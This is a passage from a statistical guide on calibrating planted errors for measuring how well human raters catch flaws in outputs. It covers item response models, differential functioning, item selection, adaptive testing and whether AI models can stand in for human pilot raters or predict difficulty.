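Rater DA came last on the family essays and second on the work essays, so the ranking of raters depended on the topic. Leniency doesn't explain all of the variation, since AM's estimated discrimination was 1.00 for family and about 0.5 for the other topics. But Wang and colleagues report these values without standard errors, and each is based on only about 70 to 110 essays, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. The study is also only evidence by analogy, because its raters graded essays and didn't look for planted errors.

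The team can sort the planted errors by subject before looking at the results, estimate each rater's ability separately for each subject, and correlate the two sets of estimates. Noise lowers this correlation, so the team should divide it by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets. A set's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between raters. If the correlation is 0.45 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the corrected value is 0.75. With 40 raters, though, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to the maximum of 1, so finding errors in the two subjects could take largely separate skills or a single one.

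If the skills do differ, each skill needs its own set of errors and its own ability estimate. A team that can't do this can still report one ability, as long as it states the mix of subjects and keeps that mix the same for everyone.

### Differential functioning

An error can pass the checks above and still be harder to find for one group of raters than for another of equal ability. To test for this, the analyst estimates the error's difficulty separately for each group and uses anchor errors to put the estimates on a common scale.

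Suppose the error has a difficulty of 0.2 for specialists, with a standard error of 0.32, and 1.4 for generalists, with a standard error of 0.35 (invented numbers). The test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (1.4 − 0.2)/√(0.32² + 0.35²) = 1.2/0.47 ≈ 2.5

If the error were equally hard for both groups, a z at least this far from zero would occur about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 logits, so the effect could be small or very large.

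This looks convincing for an error that the team suspected in advance, but less so if it is the largest difference among sixty. Even if none of the sixty errors functions differently, there is about an even chance that at least one will have a z this large. Dividing the 5% significance level by 60 guards against this, but raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.34. The difference would then have to be about 1.6 logits, and this error would no longer count as functioning differently.

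The stricter rule makes real differences hard to find. With these standard errors, the ordinary test detects a true difference of one logit 56% of the time, and the stricter one only 11%. Raising that to 80% would take about 140 raters in each group, even for an error of middling difficulty. A non-significant result from a small pilot is therefore very weak evidence that an error works equally well in both groups. An approach that needs fewer raters is to pick the five errors with the largest differences and test only those on new raters, which lowers the required z to 2.58.

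The anchors may also function differently between the groups. If half of them are one logit harder for generalists than for equally able specialists, the link between the scales shifts by about half a logit. The affected anchors then look only half a logit too hard for generalists, and the sound ones look half a logit too easy. The team should choose anchors whose subject both groups know, then re-estimate the link without any anchors the test flags. It should also compare the groups' false alarms to check whether one group is stricter.

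Once the team finds a real difference, it can give the error a separate difficulty for each group. The error then still helps measure raters within each group but no longer affects the comparison between groups.

A very small pretest can't establish any of this. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, planted three errors in a software specification for AI agents to review, and first showed the specification to a programmer and two clinical psychologists. All three noticed a problem with an intrusive data-collection scheme that was hard to opt out of. Only the programmer caught a database vulnerability, and also came close to a contradiction between real-time and once-a-day processing but did not identify it. Fukui concluded that non-technical people could detect the data-collection problem, while the other two errors required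 technical expertise.

That is plausible, but three people are too few to show it. A catch by one person in three is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 1% to 91%, and catches by all three with a rate as low as 29%. Even if profession made no difference, the only person to catch the vulnerability would be the programmer a third of the time. If the pattern is real, the psychologists may have missed the vulnerability because they were weaker at catching errors in general, because this error was unusually hard for people in their profession, or because they skipped the technical parts of the document. Fukui's results table also gives a catch rate of about 10% for this error, which is impossible with three people. A pretest this small can reveal confusing instructions or an obviously broken planted error, but it can't calibrate difficulty.

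### Discarding errors that don't fit

Using these checks to choose which errors to keep can hide a failure of the model. If a team drafts 100 errors and discards every one that misfits, the rest will fit whether or not catching errors is a single skill. Suppose that catching an error were pure luck for all 100. With 40 raters, about eleven of the errors would still have an item–rest correlation above 0.2, and a team that kept only those would seem to have a sound short test. Discarding errors can also change what the test measures. If most of the discarded errors concern security, the remaining ones measure the ability to catch other kinds of error.

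The objection is weaker when people can verify the reason for dropping an error without the model. Anyone can run the program with the altered loop and see that there is no bug. The objection applies fully when the only reason is a poor fit statistic. The team should set its rules for dropping errors before the pilot, publish a list of every dropped error with its subject and the reason for dropping it, and report whether the raters' ranking changes when it puts back the errors it dropped only for poor fit.

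The analyst should then test the remaining errors on new raters, whose results were not used to select them. To do this, they keep the difficulties from the pilot, estimate each new rater's ability from all the errors but one, and predict whether the rater caught that one. If these predictions are no more accurate than predictions based only on each error's catch rate in the pilot, the ability estimates add nothing. In the example of pure luck, the eleven errors would fail this test, because their correlations among new raters would average about zero.

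*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) used this leave-one-out method on AI-written answers that an AI judge had marked against lists of criteria. The model gave a criterion that the answer met a higher probability than one it failed 79.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% when predicting from only the average of the answer's other marks. With every discrimination fixed at 1, the figure was 79.4%. If planted errors behave similarly, a team would gain little by discarding sound errors just because their curves are somewhat steeper or flatter than the rest.

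## Selecting errors that are neither always caught nor always missed

Some errors that pass these checks may still be useless for measuring raters. If every specialist catches a bug, planting it again takes up reviewing time without showing which specialists are better. The team needs errors that some raters catch and others miss, and that better raters are clearly more likely to catch.

### Information

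Information is the amount by which one response to an error reduces uncertainty about a rater's ability. Under the 2PL it is:

information = a²p(1 − p)

Here p is that rater's chance of catching the error. The same expression appeared in the formula for planning the pilot, where adding it up over raters gave the precision of an error's difficulty. Adding it up over the errors that one rater reviews gives the precision of the rater's ability:

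standard error of θ = 1/√(Σ a²p(1 − p))

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the rater has an even chance of catching the error. It falls to 0.16 at a catch rate of 20% or 80% and to about 0.05 at 5% or 95%. A team that keeps only errors with catch rates between 20% and 80% therefore gets from each one at least 64% of the information its discrimination allows. The formula also squares discrimination, so an error with half the discrimination provides a quarter of the information at the same catch rate.

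Suppose the company's generalists have a mean ability of −0.5 and its specialists a mean of 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows four invented errors, with catch rates averaged over each group. The last two columns show how many errors of that kind a rater of average ability would have to review to reduce the standard error of their ability estimate to 0.4.

| Error | a | b | Generalists' catch rate | Specialists' catch rate | Errors needed, generalist | Errors needed, specialist |
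|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −2.0 | 81% | 95% | 36 | 168 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.25 | 33% | 67% | 22 | 22 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.25 | 43% | 57% | 160 | 160 |
| D | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3% | 14% | 431 | 33 |

The 20–80% band keeps B and C. Selecting by catch rate alone could even favor C, whose rates are closest to 50%, but its curve is so flat that a rater would have to review 160 errors like it instead of 22 like B. At fifty minutes per error, that adds about 115 hours per rater. An error needs a middling catch rate to provide most of the information its discrimination allows, but it also needs enough discrimination to be useful.

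The band also rejects D, although D provides about five times as much information as C about an average specialist. Ranking errors by information alone would be risky, however, because information at extreme catch rates depends heavily on details of the model that a pilot can hardly check. If raters overlook 5% of everything through inattention, the information that A provides about an average specialist falls by two-thirds, because most misses of A are then lapses. The information from B falls by only about 15%. The band is therefore a reasonable first filter, as long as the team also looks at discrimination.

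### One error for two groups

An error that suits specialists may be too hard for generalists. On the logit scale, a catch rate of 80% is ln 4, or 1.39, and a catch rate of 20% is −1.39, so the band is 2.77 logits wide. Going from the average generalist to the average specialist raises the logit of a catch by a times the gap between their abilities. One error can be in the band for both only if this rise fits inside it:

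ability gap ≤ 2.77/a

With a = 1.2, the gap can be as large as 2.3 logits. With a = 2, the limit is 1.39, so the company's gap of 1.5 is too wide. Even an error with a difficulty halfway between the two averages has catch rates of 18% and 82%.

That error would still provide twice as much information as B about both average raters, so narrowly missing the band is a poor reason to discard it. Steep errors are risky because they lose more information when their difficulty is misjudged. If the error is half a logit harder than the pilot suggested, the information it provides about the average generalist falls by 53%, compared with 27% for B. A pilot partly offsets this risk because it measures the difficulty of steep errors more precisely. With 40 raters, the standard error is at best 0.16 logits for this error and 0.26 for B.

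Raters also differ within each group. The abilities of the middle 80% of generalists span 2.56 logits, so an error can be in the band for all of these raters only if its discrimination is below about 1.1. No single kind of error will measure everyone well, so the team has to choose the errors as a set.

### Assembling a set

Suppose the team has room for twenty errors, all with a = 1.2, and can choose their difficulties. The table shows the standard error of the ability estimate for four raters: a weak generalist (at the 10th percentile, θ = −1.78), the average generalist, the average specialist and a strong specialist (at the 90th percentile, θ = 2.28).

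| Difficulties of the twenty errors | Weak generalist | Average generalist | Average specialist | Strong specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| All at 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Ten at −1, ten at 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Matching the errors' difficulty to the generalists' ability measures the generalists most precisely but hardly measures the strong specialist. Setting every error's difficulty halfway between the two average abilities gives equal precision at both averages. Spreading the difficulties out lowers precision somewhat in the middle of the ability range and raises it at both ends.

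One way to choose between such sets is to look at the rater about whom each set provides the least information, and pick the set that does best for that rater. If only the two averages matter, the set at 0.25 wins. If all four raters matter, the spread set wins, because its worst standard error is 0.56 and the others' are 0.69 and 1.02. In *A Maximin Model for Test Design with Practical Constraints* (1989), van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga give this idea a general form. The test designer specifies only the relative precision wanted at different abilities, and a linear programming algorithm finds the set with the most information in those proportions. For planted errors, the problem can be written as:

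```
maximise     y
subject to   Σ x[i] × I[i](θ[k])  ≥  r[k] × y    for every chosen ability θ[k]
             Σ x[i]  =  n
             x[i]  =  0 or 1
```

Here x[i] is 1 if error i is in the set, I[i](θ[k]) is the information that error provides about a rater of ability θ[k], n is the size of the set, and r[k] is the relative precision wanted at that ability. If every r is 1, y is the information the set provides at the ability where it provides the least. The team can add constraints, for instance to require at least five omissions or limit the total reviewing time. It should add some, because selecting errors by information alone may fill the set with one type of error.

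When the groups are far apart, the team can instead use a separate set of errors for each. If the gap were 3 logits, an error halfway between the groups with a = 1.2 would provide less than half as much information about the average rater in either group as an error matched to that rater. Separate sets gain less at the company's gap of 1.5 logits. Fifteen errors matched to each group plus five shared ones halfway would give a standard error of 0.38 for the average rater in each group, compared with 0.41 for twenty halfway errors. The team needs the five shared errors as anchors if it calibrated each set on only one group. If both groups reviewed every error in the pilot, the team needs them only to check that the common scale still holds.

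### Adaptive selection

A team can also choose errors for each rater. Yasuda, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, describe the usual procedure for a physics test under the 2PL. The computer first assumes that the student has average ability and shows the question that would be most informative for a student of that ability. After each answer, it re-estimates the student's ability and picks the most informative remaining question, until it has asked a fixed number of questions.

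Raters far from the average benefit most. The weak generalist in the table above would have to review 59 errors like B to reach a standard error of 0.4, but only 18 errors with the same discrimination and a difficulty equal to their ability. Eighteen is a best case, since nobody knows the rater's ability at the start.

This procedure is awkward to use with planted errors because someone has to score each report, which under a reason rule means reading an explanation, before the computer can choose the next error. Choosing errors in batches is more practical. Everyone starts with a few errors of middling difficulty, and the results determine whether the next session is easier or harder. If the team has measured a rater before, the rater can start from their previous estimate. When Yasuda and colleagues simulated nine ten-question tests over a course, starting each test from the previous result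 reduced the typical error in estimated ability from 0.311 to 0.249.

Always picking the most informative item means the same few items keep being used. In the simulations with five questions per test, four highly discriminating questions appeared in nearly every test, and 24 of the 30 hardly ever appeared. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) reports the same pattern for a 120-item questionnaire, where five-item adaptive tests drew on only eight items. If the same few planted errors keep appearing, raters will soon recognise them or hear about them from colleagues.

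Yasuda and colleagues limited how often each item could appear and required a balance of topics. The typical error rose from 0.277 to 0.317 with five items per test and from 0.249 to 0.269 with ten, but didn't change with fifteen. Selecting items at random, with better odds for the more useful ones, may reduce precision even less. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* found that this method used all or nearly all of the items without meaningfully reducing precision.

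*Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, describes another approach, which uses less discriminating items early in the test and saves the highly discriminating ones for later. This makes sense because steep errors are informative over only a narrow range of rater ability. Error D gives half its peak information for a rater one logit away from its difficulty, so the team will often waste it if they show it before they know roughly how good the rater is.

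### Selecting on a noisy pilot

All of these methods select errors using estimates from the pilot, so they tend to include some errors whose estimates fall in the band only by chance. If an error's true catch rate is 90%, there is a 13% chance that at most 16 of 20 raters will catch it, which puts it inside the band. With 40 raters, the chance that it lands in the band is about 4%. In an invented example, suppose a team drafts 100 errors, 60 with a true catch rate of 90% and 40 with a true rate of 60%. After a pilot with 20 raters per error, about 47 errors will be in the band, including eight that are too easy because their true rate is 90%.

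Selecting on discrimination is more dangerous, because the formula for information squares the discrimination, which magnifies any overestimate. Suppose sixty errors of medium difficulty all have a true discrimination of 1, and 40 raters review each. The standard error of each estimated discrimination is then about 0.4 at best. If the team keeps the twenty errors with the highest estimates, they will be no better than the forty it discarded, but they will appear to provide about twice as much information as they do, and the team will report standard errors that are 30% too small.

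*Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) gives a similar example with much smaller estimation errors. In a simulated pool, 100 test questions differed only through estimation error, with a standard error of 0.05 for discriminations averaging 1.4. Choosing the ten questions that looked most informative overstated the information by 20%.

The problem is worse for adaptive tests, which repeatedly pick the best item. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated tests drawn from banks of 197 and 788 multiple-choice questions. When the bank was calibrated on 500 people, the tests overstated their information by about 30% across a wide range of abilities and by nearly 40% at worst. At some abilities, more than 90% of the questions the computer chose from the larger bank had overestimated discriminations. Tests made of randomly chosen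 questions had little of this problem. The adaptive tests still measured ability more accurately than the random ones, so the main harm was that they seemed more precise than they were. A team that uses the standard errors from such a test to decide whether two raters differ will be wrong more often than it expects.

The easiest remedy is to use estimates that are less extreme in the first place. The hierarchical 2PL pulls unusual discriminations towards the average, and the Rasch model doesn't estimate discriminations at all. Another remedy is to choose errors only by how close their difficulty is to the rater's ability. Olea and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the overstatement but made the ability estimates less accurate. They also tested a method that chose questions nearly at random at first and gave more weight to information as the test went on, and it reduced the overstatement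 without any loss of accuracy.

Veldkamp and Verschoor lowered each item's estimated information to allow for uncertainty, with the largest reductions for the items that looked best. In a simulation where difficulties had a standard error of 0.3, ordinary adaptive tests had errors 6–17% larger than they would have had with perfectly known items, and the correction reduced that increase to 5–9%. The correction didn't help in another simulation, where the estimates came from 41,500 people and had little error to correct. A planted-error pilot would produce standard errors much closer to 0.3 than to those in the second simulation.

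None of this replaces new data. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe the overstatement as a problem whenever someone selects a best subset, and propose cross-validation. A large pilot could use half its raters to select the errors and the other half to estimate how informative they are. With only 40 raters per error, it is better to use all of them for selection, then re-estimate how informative the chosen errors are with the next raters who see them. The team should also avoid keeping only a small share of the errors, because Olea and colleagues found more overstatement when the bank was large relative to the test. Keeping 40 errors out of 60 is therefore safer than keeping 20 out of 400.

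### How well writers can judge difficulty

A team would need less of this selection if it could write errors of medium difficulty from the start. Two 2026 benchmarks suggest that this is hard, but both tested AI reviewers, so they apply to human raters only by analogy.

Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. The first version of the benchmark was useless for comparing the systems because its errors were so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them. Litvak made the errors harder over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. For example, Litvak deleted a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis required and, in another paper, the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

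In the final version, the eleven systems caught 54% of the errors on average, but that average doesn't show how many errors are in the band between always caught and always missed. If every system caught the same 54% and missed the rest, the average would be the same and the benchmark would provide no information for comparing them. The systems' scores on Litvak's errors did vary widely, but every system missed seven of the errors, all of them omissions.

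*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tried to control difficulty by having an AI model plant errors according to written definitions of subtle, clear and blatant errors. The model planted 357 errors of four types in 30 papers. The table shows how often nine of the reviewing systems, taken together, caught the errors in the machine-learning papers.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
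| Citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

The labels mostly ranked errors of the same type correctly by difficulty. The exception was general errors, where the systems caught the subtle ones far more often than the clear ones. The subtle ones were typos and repeated words, which matter little but are easy to spot, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. An error's seriousness is evidently different from its difficulty. The labels are also of little use for comparing errors of different types, which the benchmark's designers did not intend them for. The systems caught "blatant" citation errors less often than "subtle" typos. A team can use such labels to make sure it drafts a variety of errors, but it needs a pilot to find out how difficult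 they are.

Almost all the rates in the table are inside the 20–80% band, yet many of the errors would be useless for particular systems. Among the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt caught 13%, while Claude Code with detailed instructions caught 91%. These rates are 4.2 logits apart and the band is only 2.77 logits wide, so no single level of difficulty would put both systems inside it. Pooling raters of very different ability can hide this problem, so a team should check the band separately for each group of raters.

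### When to keep errors outside the band

Blatant errors are worth keeping as attention checks, even though they provide almost no information about ability. If attentive raters catch each one 95% of the time, only about 2% of them will miss two or more out of five, so a rater who does has probably been skimming. The check has to be easy for everyone who sees it. Errors like Error A would work for specialists, but a generalist with an 81% chance of catching each one would miss at least two out of five about 24% of the time.

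Errors that nobody catches matter when the team wants to know how many flaws get past its raters. Suppose raters catch half of the 40 errors in the band and none of ten others (invented numbers). Their catch rate is 50% without the ten and 40% with them. If real outputs contain the same kinds of flaws in the same proportions, 40% is accurate and 50% makes the review process look better than it is. Dropping the ten can also hide a whole type of flaw. If Litvak had discarded the seven errors that no system caught, the ranking of the systems would have stayed the same, but the benchmark would have lost its clearest evidence that the systems have trouble detecting omissions.

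Before keeping an error that no rater caught, someone has to confirm that it is really an error. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and had an AI model decide which comments matched them, so one or two of the seven might not be real errors, or a rater might have caught them without getting credit. The pilot data can't show whether this happened, and they can't be used to estimate a finite difficulty for these errors without a prior. The errors belong in a separate list, reported alongside the raters' abilities but not used to estimate those abilities.

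The company can also use the list later to choose errors for better raters. Error D is nearly useless for measuring the company's generalists, but for a rater with an ability of 2.5 it would provide more than twice as much information as B provides at any ability.

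## Using AI models in place of human pilot raters

A human pilot can take 2,000 hours of reviewing, and simulating people with AI models costs far less. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of having AI models take a 15-question test at between one cent and $14 per hundred simulated students.

A team could use AI models in three ways. It could have them review the outputs and fit the item response model to the errors they catch, treating them as human raters. It could ask them to predict how hard each error will be for people to find. Or it could run a small human pilot and use the AI models' difficulty estimates as a prior. None of the studies below tested any of these on planted errors that people had looked for, so all the evidence is indirect, mostly from exams and questionnaires.

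### Models as substitute raters

Zhou and colleagues compared 536 real students' answers to 15 fraction problems with those of eight model configurations, each of which took the test 536 times. When the prompt asked only for a typical student's answers, the simulated students were nearly identical to one another. The version of Gemini 3.0 Flash that reasons before answering produced three different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real students. Its simulated students' abilities averaged 1.35 standard deviations above the real students' and had about a fifth of their spread. Rasch difficulties fitted to its answers had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real students' difficulties (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation) and were typically off by 6.3 logits.

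The results improved when the prompt specified which of five skills each simulated student had mastered. With skills assigned at random, the same model's rank correlation rose to 0.86 and its typical error fell to 1.3 logits. When each skill profile was as common as among the real students, the correlation was 0.90 and the error was 0.9 logits. An error of 0.9 logits is no better than about five human raters could achieve on a question of medium difficulty.

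This was also a favorable case. The proportions came from the same 536 students whose results the models were meant to reproduce, and a team without human data wouldn't have those proportions. The problems have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Profiles didn't help every model. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the rank correlation fell from 0.54 without profiles to 0.48 with the realistic proportions.

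*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared answers from 6,245 Korean adults with answers that gpt-oss-120b gave for 1,300 personas of matching age, education, region and sex. The 14 questions used a four-point scale and asked whether people could do things like send a file or scan for malware without help. The adults chose the lowest answer 21.5% of the time for computers and 13.7% for mobile devices, while the personas chose it at most 0.3% of the time. Among people aged 60 and over with no more than primary education, 86% gave the lowest answer to every computer question, but no persona did.

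On the scale fitted to the human answers, the spread of the personas' abilities was 0.62 times the human spread for computers and 0.73 times for mobile devices. Changing the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and adding details about the personas' use of technology did not produce the missing low abilities. The personas' answers were highly consistent across questions, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.94, so a team that checked only that coefficient would have missed the problem.

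Simulated people from one model also aren't independent. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out that querying the same model repeatedly may reduce noise but doesn't add respondents. Software that treats 1,300 personas as 1,300 people will therefore report standard errors that are too small.

### When the models are too similar in ability

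Suppose forty models review four planted errors, and all have an ability of 3, well above the company's specialists. The table compares the models with generalists of average ability, using invented values.

| Error's difficulty | Generalist's chance of a catch | Model's chance of a catch | Expected misses by 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 82% | 99.3% | 0.3 |
| −1 | 62% | 98.2% | 0.7 |
| 0 | 38% | 95.3% | 1.9 |
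| 1 | 18% | 88.1% | 4.8 |

People find the first error much easier than the second, but there is a 37% chance that all forty models catch both. In that case, a fit with a prior would give the two errors the same difficulty, because the models' similar abilities compress the easy end of the scale.

Similar abilities among the models can also stretch the scale, because a 2PL fit usually sets the standard deviation of the abilities to 1. If the models' true spread is half that of the human raters, fitting each group separately makes the gaps between difficulties twice as large for the models. Near-unanimous answers can stretch a Rasch scale too. This may be why, when Song and Hong fitted the personas' answers on their own, the malware question came out 5.6 logits harder than average for computers and 8.7 for mobile devices, three to four times the whole range of the human difficulties.

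Including weak models widens the range of ability. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, fitted a Rasch model to 35 AI models' answers to 2,000 hard mathematics problems. The AI models' abilities ran from −3.4 to 2.8 logits, probably a wider range than most companies would find among their raters. But the wider range only helps if weak models miss the same errors as weak raters.

### When models and people find different things hard

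Li and colleagues compared the difficulties estimated from their 35 models with the problems' ratings on a scale for competition mathematics, and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. The models' plain error rates gave the same figure, so the item response model didn't cause the low correlation. Using only Qwen models lowered the correlation to 0.28. However, the ratings describe how hard a problem should be for people, and nobody checked them against people's answers. AI models often assign such ratings, following the human scale, so the comparison is weak evidence about what people find difficult.

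Cong and colleagues studied a task closer to a rater's. They compared 17 AI judges with the eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality correlated at 0.37. They also measured how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion by averaging the gaps between the actual ratings and those the fitted model predicted. Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, this measure correlated at only 0.15 between the people and the AI judges. When they compared only the three human experts with the seven largest AI judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for how hard the summaries were to judge.

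Cong and colleagues stress that this "residual hardness" isn't a Rasch difficulty. A large gap may mean only that the raters disagreed. An average over a few raters is also noisy, which would lower the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same summaries. The differences between criteria are more informative. On whether a summary's facts matched its source, 75% of the summaries counted as hard for the models and 51% for the people. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking facts against a source is the criterion most like looking for planted errors, and it showed the largest difference between models and people. The judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones might behave differently.

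### Asking models to predict difficulty

A model that easily finds an error might still be able to predict that people would struggle to find it. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate, from 1 to 10, the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The official difficulties came from an item response model with a lower limit for guessing, fitted to real students' answers. Zhou and colleagues cite the study when discussing simulated examinees, although the models only rated the questions and did not take the exam.

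With each model's best prompt, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Every model rated the questions too easy, usually by about one point and at worst by about three. Their typical errors were between 1.40 and 2.25 points, larger than the 1.19 that would result from giving every question the average difficulty. Naming the students' country in the prompt shifted the ratings only slightly and inconsistently. So if a team asks a model how hard an error is for generalists and then for specialists, the gap between the two answers may not reflect the real difference.

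Comparing items in pairs seems to work better than rating them singly. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six models which of two medical exam questions candidates would find harder. They compared each question with at least 40 others, in both orders, and turned the verdicts into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(question i is judged harder than question j) = σ(dᵢ − dⱼ)

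This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the rater. For the best of the six models, the resulting scale had rank correlations with the real difficulties of 0.42 and 0.44 on the two exams, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the model's direct ratings. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question were usually enough for about 95% of the benefit.

Xiong and colleagues also had 13 models answer the questions. The probability a model assigned to the correct answer predicted difficulty better than whether it answered correctly. For planted errors, the closest equivalent is probably the share of repeated reviews in which a model catches the error. The best combinations of these signals with simple features such as question length gave rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.49 on questions held back for testing, compared with 0.23 and 0.10 for the simple features alone. A single direct rating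 from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did about as well as the best combinations.

The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Difficulty for people | Estimate from models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Rasch | Rasch, from simulated answers | Rank correlation of 0.24 without profiles and up to 0.90 with them, for one model |
| Song and Hong | Rasch-type, for self-reported skills | Rasch-type, from personas' answers | Spread of ability 0.62 and 0.73 times the human spread |
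| Brant and colleagues | Item response model with guessing | Ratings | Rank correlation of 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Xiong and colleagues, physician assistants' exam | Rasch | Comparisons, ratings and answers | Rank correlation of 0.49 |
| Xiong and colleagues, physicians' exam | Share of candidates who answered correctly | Comparisons and answers | Rank correlation of 0.45 |
| Li and colleagues | Ratings on a competition scale | Rasch, from models' answers | Rank correlation of 0.34 |
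| Cong and colleagues | Residual hardness | Residual hardness | Correlation of 0.15 |

### How much a prior is worth

Even a rough prediction can serve as a prior, which the fit combines with the human data. The idea is older than language models; Xiong and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Mislevy on using other information about test questions to make calibration more stable when responses are scarce.

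The value of a prediction depends on its correlation r with the true difficulties. If the errors' difficulties have a standard deviation of τ, a prediction reduces the variance of what remains unknown from τ² to τ²(1 − r²). Information is one divided by the variance, so the prediction adds:

information = r²/(τ²(1 − r²))

One human rater adds at most 0.25 when the discrimination is 1. Dividing by what one rater adds shows how many raters per error the prediction replaces, here with τ = 1:

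| Correlation with true difficulty | Raters replaced, error with a 50% catch rate | Raters replaced, error with a 95% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 90 |

At a correlation of 0.5, about what Xiong and colleagues achieved on the exam with Rasch difficulties, the prediction replaces one or two raters out of forty for a typical error. It replaces more raters for very easy or very hard errors, because each rater's response provides little information about them.

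A prior that is too narrow can badly bias the estimate of an error's difficulty. Suppose the prior from the models is centered at −1, but the true difficulty is 1, and forty human raters provide information of 10. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about 0.8, because the human data mostly outweigh the prior. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the estimate is about −0.05, which is too low by about one logit even though its standard error is smaller, at 0.22.

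Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, report a larger benefit for estimating loadings, which measure how strongly each questionnaire item reflects the trait it is meant to measure. An item's loading resembles an error's discrimination, not its difficulty. They had a language model paraphrase the items, measured how similar the items were in meaning, and used the similarities to predict the loadings. With these predictions as priors, 50 respondents gave the same precision as 70 to 82 without them. Any prior as narrow as theirs would produce some of that gain, whatever it was based on. Feng and colleagues warn that a tight prior can make an estimate precise without making it correct, so they also checked the estimated loadings against two large public surveys and found that accuracy improved too.

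Experts can also supply priors. Swaminathan, Hambleton and colleagues studied how priors based on judgments affect the accuracy of estimates for test questions (*Small Sample Estimation in Dichotomous Item Response Models*, 2003). Zhou and colleagues cite research from 1998 in which experts' estimates of difficulty agreed only moderately with the real values. If "moderately" means a correlation of around 0.5, an expert's prior is about as informative as a model's. The people who plant the errors could produce such a prior with little effort by comparing the planted errors in pairs. None of these studies compared expert and model priors on the same items.

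### Screening out trivial errors

Models may be more useful before the pilot, for finding drafts that are too easy to be worth a rater's time. With correlations like those above, though, discarding whatever the models catch most often would throw out many good errors. Suppose the models' estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with human difficulty, and both are normally distributed. Then 44% of the errors in the models' easiest fifth are also in the easiest fifth for people, but 22% are harder than average for people.

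Small, weak models suit piloting better than the strongest ones, which may catch nearly every planted error. Even a weak model may notice two swapped digits that a tired person would miss, so a person should reread any error that every model catches before the team decides whether to drop it.

If errors are selected because a model misses them, that model's misses become a poor measure of how hard the errors are for people. This problem affects the bugs used by McAleese and colleagues, because the contractors who planted them chose them partly for being missed by an AI critic.

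### Testing the models on a random subset

A team can check whether models are a good substitute for human raters on its own planted errors by calibrating some of those errors with people. With sixty errors, it might choose twenty at random and have forty people review each. The choice has to be random because, if all twenty were of medium difficulty for the models, the team would learn little about the easy and hard errors. The team should then compare the human and model results in three respects.

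The rank correlation between the human and model difficulties shows how well humans and models agree about which errors are harder. Twenty errors are enough to show that the model difficulties are a very poor guide to the human ones, but too few to measure a moderate correlation precisely. With twenty errors, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, and one of 0.8 has an interval from about 0.55 to 0.92.

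Comparing the standard deviation of the models' difficulty estimates with that of the human estimates shows whether the models have compressed or stretched the scale. Sampling error slightly inflates the human figure. If the human estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05 and standard errors of 0.32, the true standard deviation is about √(1.05² − 0.32²), or 1.0.

The team can use the models' difficulty estimates and the raters' abilities to predict how often each group of raters will catch each error, then compare the predictions with the actual catch rates. If generalists are predicted to catch 70% of the errors and they catch 45%, the models' difficulty estimates are too low. The team should also count, separately for specialists and generalists, how many of the errors predicted to fall in the 20–80% band actually do.

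Fitting a straight line that predicts human difficulty from model difficulty easily corrects a wrong average or spread, but it can't correct a wrong order. If the line is 0.4 + 0.5 × model difficulty, an error with a model difficulty of −2 has a predicted human difficulty of −0.6. The typical distance of the twenty errors from the line is a realistic standard deviation for the prior on the other forty.

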